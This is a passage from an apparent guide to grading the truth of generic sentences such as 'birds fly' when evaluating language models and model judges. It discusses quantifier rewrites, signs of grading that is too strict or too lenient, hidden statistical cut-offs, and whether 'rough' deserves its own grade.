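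If a charity shop asked what to expect in a box of donated books, "most books are paperbacks" would be the better rewrite. *Know your exceptions* (2024) treats the version with "most" as a statement of quantity, not a generic. "Most" is also safer than the usual estimate of over 80%, because it stays true if the real share is 60%.

Sometimes the question needs rewriting. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) reports that many apparent mistakes by models disappeared once the researchers rewrote underspecified questions. If a user asks only "are books paperbacks?", a grader should find out which question the user meant before marking the answer wrong.

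No quantifier would repair the drug sentence. Both "the drug helps most patients" and "the drug helps 8% of patients" go beyond the trial's evidence. The drug might have kept 12 patients in every hundred alive while causing 4 others to die sooner, or lengthened many lives but not to two years. The two survival rates do show that for about every 13 patients treated (100 / 8 = 12.5), one more was alive after two years. For a patient with advanced cancer who was also having chemotherapy, the original sentence would be true as a claim about average survival, but it would still need the figures.

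Adding "most" makes the Borvian sentence more precise, but the mention of the law is what corrects the likely mistake about why Borvians rent. If the grader didn't know the reason, an honest rewrite would be "most Borvians rent their homes, but the survey doesn't show why".

A quantifier is useful when the reader needs to know how many and someone has counted. Even then, "many" and "few" are poor choices. Niwa and colleagues told annotators to label a claim with such words "unevaluable" unless it included a figure or a basis for comparison. For example, annotators could check that Japan spends 22.2 billion yen on scholarships for international students, but not that it spends "a large budget" on them. Changing "birds fly" to "many birds fly" makes the claim harder to check, though it may look more careful.

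### Signs of bad grading

Marking "birds fly" false because penguins don't fly treats an exception as a refutation. When Allaway and colleagues collected labels for their exceptions, they avoided this problem by asking whether each one contradicted a modified sentence such as "all birds can fly", rather than the generic itself. One way to test a grader is to present "birds fly" and "all birds fly" with the same evidence. A grader that marks both false is probably reading the generic as universal.

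A hidden 50% rule is harder to spot because it gives the right verdict on many ordinary sentences. The seven test sentences can expose it, but a model may have learned the textbook answers to those. A less familiar pair is "seahorses carry their young in a pouch", which is true, and "seahorses are male", which is false. As with the duck sentences, no percentage cut-off can give the right verdict on both. Explanations such as "only a minority do this" also suggest that the model is using a 50% rule.

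A model judge may start relying on statistics when it writes out its reasoning, as some older models did in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Evaluators can check a newer judge by collecting its verdicts on the same claims with and without written reasoning, then reading the explanations wherever the verdicts differ.

Graders can also be too lenient. If a grader answers every counterexample with "generics allow exceptions", no evidence could make them mark a generic false. Asking graders to write down beforehand what would change their verdict helps prevent this.

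### Are "true" and "false" the wrong grades?

The philosopher J. L. Austin observed that "France is hexagonal" may be good enough for a general but not for a geographer. He thought it was a mistake to insist that the sentence must be either true or false, because it is a rough description. "Birds fly" could also be called a rough description, since healthy adult penguins can't fly. "Flamingos fly" has exceptions too, but they are chicks and injured birds. Marking both sentences "true" hides this difference, and a zoologist would want to qualify only "birds fly".

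The objection is right that truth isn't the only thing to grade. A separate grade for misleadingness partly answers it, since a rough sentence often misleads people who take it as exact. But a zoologist who read "birds fly" in a textbook wouldn't be misled and could still reasonably complain. In such cases, a grader can note that the sentence is too rough for its purpose.

The label "rough" can't replace "false", though. "Snakes are slimy" is simply false, and a person who asked a chatbot about snakes needs to know that the answer was wrong. Calling a sentence rough also makes it easy to excuse a stereotype as an exaggeration of something real. There is no evidence yet that graders would agree about which sentences are rough more often than they agree about which are true.

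The objection is strongest for sentences that ordinary speakers neither clearly accept nor clearly reject, such as "ducks are female" and "books are paperbacks". If the context doesn't show how to read such a sentence, "unclear" is a more accurate grade than "true" or "false", and the grader should spend the time rewriting the sentence.
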